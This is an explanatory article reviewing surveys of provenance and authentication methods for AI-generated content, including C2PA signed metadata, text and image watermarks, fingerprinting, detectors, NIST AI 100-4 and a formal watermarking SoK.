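# Surveys of provenance and authentication methods for AI-generated content

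## What the surveys study and the methods they compare

Provenance and authentication methods are used to find out where digital content came from, whether anyone has altered it, and whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system made it. Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of the content. Authentication is checking claims about that origin and looking for later changes. Both became pressing after 2022, when tools such as ChatGPT let almost anyone generate realistic text, pictures and speech. The European Union, China, South Korea and several US states have since passed laws on labelling AI-generated content. The methods come from cryptography, signal processing and machine learning, which use different terms and have different ideas of what counts as secure, so a number of surveys try to compare the methods.

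### One image, from download to repost

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded high street and posts it on a social network. A second person takes a screenshot of the post and shares it with a caption naming a real town. A third person sees the screenshot and wants to know where the picture came from. How much they can find out depends on the method they use and on how many times the picture has been copied and reposted.

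When the original download is available, the quickest check is to read its metadata, which is information stored with the file but separate from the pixels, such as what tool made the picture and when. Cameras and editing programs have written metadata for decades. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began adding metadata to its images in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company follows the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Anyone with the file can rewrite plain metadata, so a forger could replace the reference to ChatGPT with the name of a camera.

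Cryptography offers a remedy that combines hashing and signing. A hash function computes a short code from a file of any size. With a cryptographic hash, the same file always gives the same code, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. Storing the hash beside the picture would reveal accidental damage. However, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that this would not stop a forger, who can alter the picture, compute a new hash and replace the old one.

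Signing removes that option. The signer holds a secret key, *sk*, and publishes a matching public key, *pk*. The signer computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *x*) for content *x*. Anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *x*, σ), which returns "true" if the signature matches both the key and the content. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, define a scheme as unforgeable if an attacker who has the public key, a genuine message and its signature has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature for any different message. "Negligible" means that the chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security level rises.

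In the C2PA system, the signed record, called a manifest, contains the picture's metadata and a hash of the picture. The signature covers both, so tampering with either one can be detected. Recipients rely on certificate authorities to confirm whose public key they are using, much as they do for websites. These organisations check identities and vouch for keys.

Provenance metadata can fail when a picture is posted online. Many platforms strip metadata from uploads, often to protect users' privacy, since it can reveal where and when someone took a photograph. Most also recompress images, which changes the bytes, so a manifest that survived would no longer match the picture. Even intact metadata helps only if the platform checks for it. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the press-standards body that maintains one of the common metadata formats, describes a March 2026 study by the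 publication Indicator. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not recognise the same images, apparently because they did not read the field where Meta had recorded their origin.

Taking a screenshot on a phone copies the pixels on the display into a new file but leaves the original file's metadata and signature behind. An image can therefore lose its provenance record without anyone forging or breaking anything.

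### What remains in the pixels

A watermark is more likely than metadata to survive a screenshot, because it is part of the content that the screenshot copies. The simplest kind overwrites the last binary digit of each colour value in the image. This shifts each value by at most one step on a scale of 256, which is too little for anyone to notice, but ordinary compression destroys the watermark. More robust methods spread a pattern over the whole picture, for instance by adjusting its balance of coarse and fine detail, or train one neural network to add a pattern and another to find it. Since May 2026, OpenAI's images have carried both C2PA metadata and a watermark called SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. OpenAI reasons that the metadata can hold more information, while the watermark may survive a screenshot.

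Many text watermarks work by influencing the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from candidates according to their probabilities. In one well-known scheme, software uses the preceding text to sort the candidates into a "green" list and a "red" list, then raises the probability of the green ones. The result reads like ordinary prose, but a program that knows the sorting rule can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens and finding more than chance would produce.

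Some watermarks carry a message, such as an identifier for the model, while for others a detector can tell only whether the watermark is present. Researchers judge watermarks on how well they resist removal and forgery, how they affect the quality of the content, and how reliably a detector finds them.

Fingerprinting leaves the image unchanged. Someone computes a short code from the image and stores it in a database, and a checker later computes the code again and searches for a match. A cryptographic hash can't match a screenshot to the original because their bytes differ. Fingerprinting systems for altered copies instead use a *perceptual* or "soft" hash, computed from a reduced version of the image, so that similar pictures give the same or nearly the same code. Platforms already use such codes to catch copies of known illegal images. The method works only if somebody registered the original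 beforehand. Two unrelated pictures can also produce matching codes, so Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a person review the matches.

An AI company could log everything its models produce. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content*, object that this needs a lot of storage and co-operation between companies, and that the logs could expose private conversations. Logging also fails for open models, because people can run them on their own computers, where no company keeps a record.

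If nobody marked or registered the picture, the third person can only use a detector, a classifier that estimates from the content's own features whether AI made it. Some detectors examine things a person could in principle see, such as shadows that do not fit the lighting. Others measure statistical traces, like an unusual distribution of fine detail in an image or, in text, how predictable each word is to a language model. Detectors are attractive mainly because they need no help from whoever made the content. They can run on the download, the post or the screenshot, though each round of compression may blur the traces they depend on. New generators also leave different traces, so a detector trained on last year's images may do badly on this year's.

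In the methods above, a "fingerprint" is a code that someone looks up in a database. Some researchers, including Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) in *Signals of Provenance*, instead use the word for the traces that a particular generator leaves in its output, which detectors look for.

### Two ways to be wrong

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags an image as AI-made. Flagging a real photograph is a false positive, and passing an AI image as real is a false negative. For any given detector, raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Which error is worse depends on the use. A teacher accusing a student of cheating has reason to fear false positives, while a bank screening for cloned voices may care more about false negatives.

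The false positive rate is the share of real content that a test wrongly flags. People often mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong, which can be much higher. In an invented example, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20% checks 10,000 images, of which 500 are AI-generated. It flags 400 of the AI images and 95 of the 9,500 real ones, so nearly one flag in five is wrong. That share rises as AI images become rarer.

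Watermark detectors make both kinds of error too, because they also look for a statistical pattern in content that editing may have damaged. A forged signature, by contrast, has a negligible chance of passing as long as the key stays secret, so the usual problem with signatures is that they are missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the presence of a C2PA manifest as evidence but draws no conclusion from its absence. OpenAI's public checking tool likewise draws no conclusion if it finds neither metadata nor a watermark. According to the company's help page, the image may predate the marking, come from a product that does not mark its output, or have lost its watermark through editing.

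### Origin and truth

If the third person uploads the screenshot to that tool and it finds the watermark, they have good reason to think the picture came from OpenAI's software, but they do not know who asked for it. OpenAI also cautions that the result does not confirm that the picture is accurate, unedited or in its proper context.

Discussions of provenance and authentication tend to conflate whether AI was used, who issued the file, and whether what it shows is true. Watermarks and detectors mainly help determine whether AI was used, and even for that question a yes or no answer can be too simple. For example, phone cameras routinely adjust photographs with AI, and an editor might use AI to fill the gap left by removing one lamp post from a photograph of a real street.

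Signatures are the strongest evidence of who issued a file, but they identify the owner of the key, which may be a software company or a camera maker rather than the person who made the file. A signature also doesn't show whether the signer's statement is true. A camera, for example, can sign a picture that its own software has already altered. NIST compares a signature to notarisation because it records that the signer attested to the metadata, and any further confidence has to come from trust in the signer.

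None of these methods establishes whether content is true. An AI-generated picture may fairly illustrate a real flood, while a genuine, correctly signed photograph of an old flood is misleading if its caption gives today's date. Young and colleagues make the same point about signed provenance, even though they work for Microsoft, which co-founded the C2PA and has reason to favor it. Ide and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often took information about a file's origin as a sign that its content was true.

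### A loose word

In public debate, "watermarking" often covers most of the methods above. For *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) read laws, bills and official guidance from the US and the EU. They found that the word sometimes meant invisible marks only, sometimes visible and invisible marks, sometimes marks plus metadata, and sometimes every technique for tracing content. They prefer a narrower meaning, though their own paper has a heading on "metadata watermarks".

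The verb "embed" is probably part of the problem. A 2023 White House executive order, since revoked, defined watermarking as embedding information in AI outputs. Metadata is also embedded, in the sense that it sits in the same file as the picture. But a screenshot loses the information in the metadata fields, while information in the pixels may survive. A rule that requires "a watermark" without specifying which kind could be met with metadata that is lost the first time the picture is uploaded.

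The narrower meaning of "watermark" is also the older one. Thirteenth-century papermakers fixed wire patterns in their moulds, which left a mark in the sheet itself that identified the mill. From here on, "watermark" means a signal in the content that a matching detector can find, and excludes metadata, signed or not. Watermarks are imperceptible unless otherwise noted.

### The surveys and their scope

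A survey collects and organises many studies, usually without adding new measurements. Each individual study produces new evidence on a narrow question. Ide and colleagues, for example, interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, about the AI labels they encounter on social media. A systematisation of knowledge (SoK), a type of survey common in computer security, applies shared definitions and threat models to a field. Threat models are explicit assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. For their SoK, Zhao and colleagues reviewed more than 100 peer-reviewed papers, along with preprints, the EU's AI Act and the C2PA specifications. The format makes rival schemes comparable, but it has the same gaps as the literature it covers and goes out of date quickly when generators are changing every few months.

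Most of the main surveys cover text, images and audio. The broadest is the NIST overview by Chandra, Dunietz and colleagues (November 2024), which covers watermarks, metadata and detectors across text, images, audio and video. Zhao and colleagues cover the same four media but concentrate on watermarks, which they define formally. *SoK: On the Role and Future of AIGC Watermarking* (2024), by researchers at Zhejiang University, classifies watermarks for various media by their core properties and reviews how different countries govern them. Two shorter papers come from a 2025 workshop on watermarking. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (Cao, 2025) reviews techniques for text, visual media and audio, and *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* (Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) sorts image, audio and text watermarks by the point at which a developer adds them. Detectors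 have their own surveys, so many that NIST gives only representative examples.

Other works are surveys only in a loose sense. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026) is an independent security analysis of the C2PA specifications. Fábrega and colleagues (June 2026) systematise 49 policy documents, 43 of them bills or enacted laws, without limiting them to those that regulate a particular type of media.

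The study by Young and colleagues, from January 2026, compares signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, alone and in combination, for images, audio and video. They leave text out because C2PA metadata needs a structured file, such as a PDF or an Office document, to hold it, and because text watermarks work poorly on short passages and can be defeated by paraphrasing. Those reasons are fair, but the EU's AI Act still requires providers to mark synthetic text as well as images, audio and video, as far as technically feasible. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU to comply.

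## The US government's overview: NIST AI 100-4

The broadest of these surveys began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to report on existing tools and standards for handling AI-generated content, and on new ones worth developing. The report was to cover authenticating content and tracking its provenance, labelling and detecting synthetic content, preventing AI systems from producing sexual images of children or of real people without their consent, and testing the software used for these purposes. According to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*, the Secretary was to send the report to the White House budget director and the national security adviser, with NIST's survey as groundwork.

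NIST released a draft in April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. It lists nearly fifty submissions, from rights groups, the C2PA and companies that sell watermarks or detectors. The final version, released on 20 November 2024, is narrower than the draft, which had included asserting ownership among its aims and copyright problems among the harms. It is an overview rather than a standard, so it places no duties on anyone.

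### Two families of methods

NIST sorts the technical methods into two families. "Provenance data tracking" records where content came from, through watermarks or through signed or unsigned metadata, and works for real photographs as well as synthetic ones. "Synthetic content detection" means working out afterwards whether content is synthetic, by reading those records or examining the content itself. Watermarking belongs to both families, because a watermark added to track content can later be used to detect that it is synthetic.

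That usage is wider than this report's, in which a detector does not rely on an embedded mark. NIST uses "content authentication" more narrowly than usual, to mean only the use of provenance methods to show that something is *not* synthetic.

NIST expects provenance records to help broad audiences, while detectors that analyse the content itself may suit trained analysts better. It suggests several layers of protection for investigations, elections and defence. It leaves education, regulation and market incentives mostly out of scope, but warns that the technical methods may not succeed without them.

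### Why watermarks involve trade-offs

The more information a watermark carries, the harder it is to keep it both robust and unnoticeable. NIST explains this trade-off by treating a watermark as a message sent through a noisy channel. The channel consists of the small changes that software can make to the content without anyone noticing. The noise is whatever happens to the content later, such as compression, cropping or a deliberate attack. Repeating the message protects it against noise, but each repetition uses up more of the available changes.

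Suppose an image has room for 990 hidden bits and an edit flips each bit with a probability of 30%. A 10-bit message can be repeated 99 times. If the detector takes a majority vote over the copies of each bit, it gets a bit wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. A 90-bit message can be repeated only 11 times, so the detector gets about 8% of the bits wrong, or around seven errors in the message. Error-correcting codes use the room better than plain repetition, but the amount of room still limits how long a message can be recovered reliably. A designer can make more room by changing the image more heavily, but this lowers its quality.

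Some methods make a watermark robust without repeating the message, for instance by hiding it in a representation of the image that rotation does not change. Text has much less room for a hidden message than images or sound, and most text watermarks carry no message beyond their own presence.

By late 2024 researchers had found ways to remove most of the watermarks they studied. An attacker can remove an image watermark by adding random noise and having a denoising model rebuild the picture. Researchers have proved that this works against any watermark that keeps the image close, pixel by pixel, to an unmarked original. The proof does not cover watermarks that shape the image from the start of generation, but attackers have removed some of those too, given enough access to the detector or a large set of marked images. For text, the attacker asks a second model to paraphrase. In one experiment,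 repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 20% for passages of about 225 words, while another study found that paraphrasing reduced detection only slightly for passages longer than about 400 words. NIST leaves open how much the required effort and computing power would deter real attackers.

Watermarks can also be forged. For some text watermarks, researchers used their own unmarked model to generate text that detectors attributed to someone else's model 80% of the time. Robust watermarks have an additional weakness, because an attacker can insert a few offensive words into a marked passage and detectors will still attribute the whole passage to the original model.

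Developers must also decide who may run the watermark detector. If they keep it private, users must trust each company's service and may have to consult a different one for each AI tool. A public detector lets anyone build a checker that covers many tools at once, but it also lets an attacker edit an image repeatedly until the detector no longer finds the mark. Neither choice helps much with open models, because whoever runs the code can usually turn off the watermarking.

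### Metadata, and how watermarks support it

Metadata can hold plenty of information, but it can be hard to protect or find. NIST compares metadata kept in the file with metadata kept in an outside repository. Metadata in the file is easier to read and update, but anyone who copies the file can change or strip it. A repository record remains available after the file is stripped, as long as people can still find the right record. In 2024, such repositories did not exist on a wide scale.

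A more detailed provenance history is more useful, but it also reveals more information. NIST warns that, in extreme cases, leaked metadata could enable human rights abuses. The C2PA recommends that tools record metadata only after users opt in, but it cannot force toolmakers to comply.

Signatures also bring practical problems. A camera that signs pictures offline must store its secret key, which a thief might extract. Freelance photographers who want to sign in their own names must obtain certificates and either protect their keys or entrust them to someone else. News organisations often rely on freelancers and eyewitnesses, who are less likely to have the tools or knowledge to sign their work. If an attacker compromises a certificate authority, false identities can pass as genuine.

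NIST sees watermarks and metadata as complementary, for much the same reasons that OpenAI later gave for using both. A system can link the two more closely by putting an identifier in the watermark and using it to look up the full metadata record in a repository. A perceptual hash can also be used to find the record, without changing the content. The C2PA calls either kind of link a "soft binding". When NIST wrote, the C2PA specification allowed soft bindings but did not yet name any supported watermark or perceptual hash for them.

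This arrangement fails if the watermark is unreadable or if nobody maintains the repository, and a forged identifier could lead to the wrong record. NIST suggests that cryptographic authentication inside the watermark would make forgery harder, but it takes up some of the watermark's capacity. Common digital signatures are 512 bits long, far longer than either message in the example above.

### Detectors and labels

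NIST describes detection based only on the content as a "cat-and-mouse game" in which generators improve as soon as a new detector appears. Human reviewers can help, at considerable cost. In one 2023 study, experienced chatbot users classified answers correctly 61% to 100% of the time, but other studies found performance near chance. Some tools also estimate which system made the content and for what purpose. Analysts may value these estimates, but ordinary users may find them harder to interpret.

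NIST cites research in which people trusted content less when a label marked its provenance as incomplete or falsified than when they saw no provenance information, even if the content was honest. If that effect is widespread, showing a damaged provenance record could be worse than showing nothing. That would be a serious problem because ordinary sharing often breaks these records.

### What a fair test requires

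NIST says a fair test needs data that resemble what a detector will be used on. The real and synthetic samples should have realistic subjects, languages, accents and lengths, with the usual compression and background noise, and should include deliberate attempts at evasion. Some synthetic samples should come from generators that were not used in the detector's training, because detectors tend to do best on familiar ones. Building a dataset that meets all these conditions was still difficult, even for fairly narrow uses.

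Many studies measure detectors by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. AUC combines results from all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Some researchers instead fix a very low false positive rate, such as 0.01%, and report how much synthetic content the detector still catches. On a million essays written by people, that rate would produce 100 false accusations, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 1%. NIST does not set a passing score, because an acceptable score depends on the consequences of an error.

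A watermark test should measure detection in unaltered content, after ordinary edits, and after attacks. It should also measure quality, both when the watermark is added and after an attack has removed it, because an attacker who ruins the picture gains little. A good result still depends on which attacks the testers chose, and mainstream tests often leave out known attacks.

The most conspicuous gap in measurement is for metadata. The C2PA had assessed its own system mainly by considering how it might harm people, which does not measure how well the system delivers its intended benefits. NIST asks for quantitative tests of those benefits. It also observes that mainstream evaluations rarely cover bias, privacy, explainability or accountability.

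### Sexual abuse images

A separate chapter covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and intimate images of real people made or shared without their consent (non-consensual intimate images, or NCII). NIST follows the development of an AI system, from filtering training data to blocking prompts and outputs to sharing hashes of confirmed images. Stricter filters miss less abusive material but remove more lawful material, which can make a model worse at other tasks. LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset, contained real CSAM despite its developers' attempts at filtering. Even models trained on clean data may be able to produce abusive images, because they can combine concepts learned from separate images.

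Sharing perceptual hashes of confirmed images is risky because AI models can reconstruct images from some of these hashes. A leaked hash database could expose victims again.

Watermarks and metadata look weak against AI-generated sexual abuse imagery. Offenders often use freely available models and can remove the safeguards, and labeling an image "AI-generated" does not undo the harm to the person depicted. Someone might even mark a real abuse image as synthetic so that investigators give it less attention. Testing is also legally risky, because a developer who checks whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material may create illegal material. When NIST wrote the report, US law offered companies no immunity for such tests.

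### Objections to the draft

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, praised the draft's coverage in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) but found no account of how the methods would work together across many platforms. It asked NIST to propose a process for bringing together AI developers, platforms, researchers and users. The final version discusses the difficulty of scaling up watermarks and metadata and calls for co-ordination and global standards, but it proposes no such process. The group also counted eight calls for more research in the draft and wanted NIST to say which companies should give independent researchers the necessary data. The final version recommends sharing datasets and code but does not name anyone who should open their systems.

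NIST went further towards meeting the Center for Democracy & Technology's complaint about CSAM and NCII, but did not fully resolve it. The group had argued that a filter cannot detect consent, and that broad filters against NCII would suppress lawful sexual, medical and artistic material. The final text acknowledges that consent is rarely evident from an image and that many nude images are consensual. But it still covers CSAM and NCII in one chapter and still suggests training filters on sexually explicit content in general.

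Partnership on AI, a non-profit with members from industry, academia, media and civil society, objected to NIST's vocabulary. It distinguishes "direct disclosure", which people can see or hear, from "indirect disclosure", which software has to read. A caption saying "made with AI" is direct, while a covert watermark or embedded metadata is indirect. The organisation, which had published a glossary of the indirect methods, wanted NIST to use the two terms throughout so that readers would keep in mind the people who eventually see a label. NIST explains the terms in its section on labels but elsewhere refers mostly to overt and covert watermarks. Partnership on AI also asked for a separate, fuller treatment of signed metadata. The final version largely meets this request, with one subsection on how signatures authenticate metadata and another on their security.

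The World Privacy Forum (2024), a US research group, worried about what provenance records might reveal and warned that copying metadata between systems would create "multiple windows for legitimate or illegitimate access, sharing and exposure". The final text refers to "many windows for legitimate and illegitimate access, sharing, and exposure", which suggests that NIST adopted the wording almost unchanged. NIST did not take up the Forum's complaint about biometric data stored in metadata, such as face prints, and mentions biometrics only as something that synthetic content could fool. The Forum also wanted NIST to study "metrology", meaning whether the tests measure what they should. NIST's remarks on reproducibility and weak attacks partly address this, but do not amount to a programme for evaluating the tests.

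### Research gaps and later work

NIST ends most of its technical sections with a list of open problems. For watermarks, these include determining when the proofs of insecurity apply in practice, testing audio and video watermarks properly, and studying how often users try to remove or forge them. NIST would also like watermarks built into a model's weights, which would be harder to switch off, and a scheme that combines the reach of public detection with the security of private detection.

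For metadata, NIST AI 100-4 raises the questions of how to attach records to plain text, which details to record, and how to protect signing keys on offline devices. For detection, the open problems include finding the synthetic part of a mostly real image, handling phone calls and recompressed files, and combining evidence from several methods. NIST also calls for research into how different groups of people understand labels.

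NIST has since worked on some of these problems through GenAI, a programme that tests generators and detectors against each other. In its first text pilot, teams built systems that either summarised collections of news-style articles or tried to tell machine-written summaries from human ones. NIST (2025) counted 48 valid generator submissions from six teams and 348 detector submissions from eleven. It reported that most detectors failed to identify text from some generators, that some detectors recognised text from almost every generator, and that detectors improved from round to round. The pilot provided the kind of shared test that the 2024 overview had found lacking, though only for one narrow writing task. NIST (2026) plans to extend the work to test whether generated narratives, including misleading ones, are believable.

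Progress on images is harder to judge. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) assumes wholly AI-generated pictures, so that pilot cannot show how well detectors find an altered patch in a real photograph. A newer deepfake project in NIST's *GenAI* programme comes closer to testing this. Its designers create synthetic people, swap their faces and bodies, and add attacks meant to fool detectors. To justify a harder benchmark, they cite a 45–50% drop in detector performance between academic tests and operational use, but the project page gives no results.

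A watermark challenge that tests both embedding and detection was due to start in October 2026. Late that month, NIST listed it as ongoing but said it had still to publish the evaluation plan. The programme lists no challenge for metadata or labels, so NIST's own testing still doesn't measure the benefits of metadata. Other researchers have taken up some of the remaining questions, notably Golaszewski and colleagues, who independently analysed the security of C2PA, and Young and colleagues, who compared combined methods.

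In January 2025, two months after the overview came out, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had mandated it. The revocation did not itself withdraw the document, and NIST's publication record lists the November 2024 version. The overview remains a voluntary reference, and its evidence extends only to 2024.

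## A formal survey of watermarking by Zhao and colleagues

NIST treated watermarking as one method among several, but Zhao and colleagues devote their *SoK* to it and try to define exactly what a watermark should do. They published it in November 2024, the same month as NIST's final version, and revised it in June 2025. Most of the fourteen authors work at universities, with one at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.

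Zhao and colleagues reviewed papers from the early 2000s onwards, mainly from leading security, AI and multimedia conferences. They favoured work on generative AI that offered definitions, threat models, evaluations or technical advances, or that identified unsolved problems. They give no search terms and do not say how many papers they rejected, so nobody could repeat the selection. The survey's main contribution is a set of definitions, so this matters less than it would in a survey that pooled results, where it would be a serious flaw. The ratings deserve more caution because several of the authors invented schemes that the survey compares. Only one of the nine schemes gets the top rating on all six criteria, and it is an image watermark that three of the survey's authors designed.

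### The case for watermarks

Zhao and colleagues reject logging every output, partly because of the storage it requires and the privacy risks. They also object to detectors, because a detector's error rate is measured only on particular datasets. In the studies they cite, the rate is typically above one in 1,000, and it is not guaranteed to hold for writers or subjects that the datasets left out. Detectors also have fewer differences to find as generators improve. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier because of its low accuracy.

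A watermark avoids both problems because the provider deliberately creates the difference and can calculate in advance how often it would appear by chance. But a watermark works only if the provider marks its output, and only people with access to the right detector can use it.

### Four algorithms

The survey's notation uses *M* for a generative model, π for a prompt and *x* for the response. Every watermarking scheme has an algorithm that generates marked responses, Watermark(*gk*, π) → *x*, where *gk* is the generation key. It also needs at least one of three algorithms for checking content:

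- Detect(*dtk*, *x*) returns true or false, depending on whether it finds the watermark.
- Decode(*dck*, *x*) recovers a hidden message, if there is one.
- Attribute(*ak*, *x*) returns true only if *x* exactly matches something the marked model produced.

This notation gives each algorithm its own key, but many schemes use the same key for some or all of them. A "zero-bit" watermark signals only its own presence, while a "multi-bit" watermark also carries a message, *m*.

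When Detect returns true, it means only that the content is not independent of the detection key, not that AI wrote it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives translation as an example. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the translation carries the watermark even if a person wrote the original.

### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced the green-red method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, software feeds the previous token into a keyed function whose output looks random, and uses that output to sort the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The language model gives every token a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logits of the green tokens and then chooses a token as usual.

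A detector with the same key can work out the colours again without the prompt or the model. It counts the green tokens and computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is how far *G* exceeds the average expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much *G* normally varies by chance.

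Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Someone writing without the key would average 100, so *z* = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.24. Slightly more than one unmarked passage in 100,000 would score that high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. The passage counts as marked, though 128 green tokens would not have been enough. In their test on 200-token passages, with δ set to 2, marked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens and 98.4% were detected.

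The same proportion of green tokens is weaker evidence in a shorter passage. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, which is still 65%, *z* is only about 1.9, and about one unmarked passage in 25 would have at least as many green tokens. At a constant proportion, *z* grows with the square root of the passage's length, so doubling *z* takes four times as much text.

Predictable text carries little watermark signal because the model has few real choices. Setting δ to 2 multiplies the odds of choosing green by about 7.4. If a green token and a red token are equally likely, the green one's probability rises from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack", the token "Obama" might have a probability of 99.9%. If "Obama" is red, setting δ to 2 raises the probability of the green alternatives from 0.1% to only about 0.7%. The model still almost always writes "Obama", and that token provides no evidence of the watermark.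 A stricter version of the scheme bans red tokens. It can be detected from only 16 tokens, but it could prevent the model from writing "Obama".

Experts disagree about how much this affects computer code. Anthropic expects code to carry less of a watermark than some other text because code often has to be exact. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told a reader that most code leaves plenty of choice in things like variable names, spacing and the order of terms in a sum.

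### False positives for any content

Zhao and colleagues say that a detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for every fixed piece of content *x*,

Pr[Detect(*dtk*, *x*) → true] ≤ ε

The probability is over the random choice of the detection key, *dtk*, with the content fixed, so the limit must hold for content of any style or language, without assumptions about how people write. If it held only for typical writing, the detector might flag some kinds of content much more often than others.

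Repetitive text makes this definition hard to meet. If a text is one word repeated 200 times, the green-red method gives every token the same colour, because each follows the same word. For half of all keys that colour is green, which makes *z* about 14. The false positive rate for this text is therefore about 50% instead of 3 in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recognised that repeated phrases could cause false positives and suggested counting each repeated pair of tokens only once.

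Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, concluded that the scheme does not appear to both meaningfully limit false positives for all strings and reliably detect unedited output. Zhao and colleagues gave green-red schemes their top rating for false positives, which may be higher than their own definition justifies.

### Robustness to a channel

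The survey calls anything that might alter content before it reaches the detector a "channel", ℰ. A detector is robust to a channel if, for every prompt, there is at most a probability ε that both the original response *x* meets a condition *P* and Detect returns false for the altered version ℰ(*x*). The condition usually requires *x* to contain enough randomness to hold a watermark.

No useful watermark is robust to every channel, because a channel could discard the text and always return "Good morning". A detector that found the watermark in that output would also have to flag everyone who writes "Good morning".

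Anyone who claims that a watermark is robust has to specify which changes the claim covers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a 1,000-token text made entirely of green tokens, 200 of which are changed by an attacker who knows the rule. Each change can turn both that token and the next one red, because every token determines the colours for its successor. In the worst case 600 green tokens remain, and *z* is still about 6.3. This calculation covers only substitutions, though, and a model that paraphrases the whole passage can change far more than a fifth of the tokens.

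Fragile watermarks still have uses. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to keep AI-generated images out of its training data. Most users have no reason to remove a watermark that serves only this purpose.

### Watermarks that preserve the model's output

The simplest way to check whether a watermark lowers quality is to have people or other models compare marked and unmarked responses. Such tests can miss problems with prompts that nobody tried. The survey's mathematical measure, distortion, covers every possible prompt:

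distortion = max over *m*, π of ½ Σ |Pr[*M*(π) → *x*] − Pr[Watermark(*gk*, *m*, π) → *x*]|

The first probability is the chance that the ordinary model gives response *x* to prompt π. The second is the same chance for the watermarked model when it hides message *m*, averaged over random generation keys *gk*. The sum, Σ, covers all possible responses *x*. Halving it avoids counting each shift in probability twice, since a gain for one response is a loss for another. "Max" means using the message and prompt that give the largest total. The result ranges from 0, when the two models' probabilities are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

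Suppose a model would complete "The soup was" with "hot" 90% of the time and "warm" 10% of the time. A green-red scheme makes one of the two words green, with δ = 2. The probability of "hot" rises to about 98.5% if "hot" is green and falls to about 55% if "warm" is green. Averaged over keys, it is about 77%. The scheme has shifted 13 percentage points from "hot" to "warm", so the distortion for this choice is 0.13.

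Aaronson devised a method at OpenAI in autumn 2022 that avoids this. It leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, give the formulas. A keyed function uses the preceding tokens to assign each candidate token *v* a number *r*(*v*) between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

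*r*(*v*)^(1/*p*(*v*))

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gave the token. If that probability is 0.5, the formula squares *r*. If it is 0.1, the formula raises *r* to the tenth power, so an unlikely token wins only when its number is very close to 1. Over random keys, each token wins with exactly its original probability. The method is known as the Gumbel watermark, after the mathematical trick behind it.

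To test a text, the detector recomputes *r* for each token and adds up −ln(1 − *r*), which is large when *r* is close to 1. In unmarked text, each token adds 1 on average. In marked text the average is higher, because the software favoured tokens with high *r*. If the model always has two equally likely options, each token adds 1.5 on average, so 200 tokens score about 300, which is about seven standard deviations above the average of 200 for unmarked text. If the model has only one option, it writes that token whatever its *r*, and the average stays at 1.

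According to Aaronson, a colleague at OpenAI implemented and tested the scheme, but the company's leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they feared losing customers to competitors that didn't watermark their text. Google later used a similar method in the text version of SynthID, and Claude's text watermark is a version of Google's.

The survey classes the Gumbel watermark as "distortion-free", provided that no sequence of preceding tokens repeats. A watermark is distortion-free if no efficient algorithm given a single response can tell whether the watermark is on, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. The guarantee does not extend to several responses. If many people ask the same question, the same preceding tokens produce the same pseudorandom numbers, and the basic method keeps making the same choices. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an image model that makes excellent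 pictures, but only of dogs.

Undetectability is a stronger guarantee. An observer who sends any number of prompts, choosing each one after seeing the earlier responses, still has only a negligible advantage in telling the marked model from the original. The watermark therefore cannot noticeably worsen any measure of quality that a computer can calculate efficiently, because otherwise the observer could use that measure to detect it.

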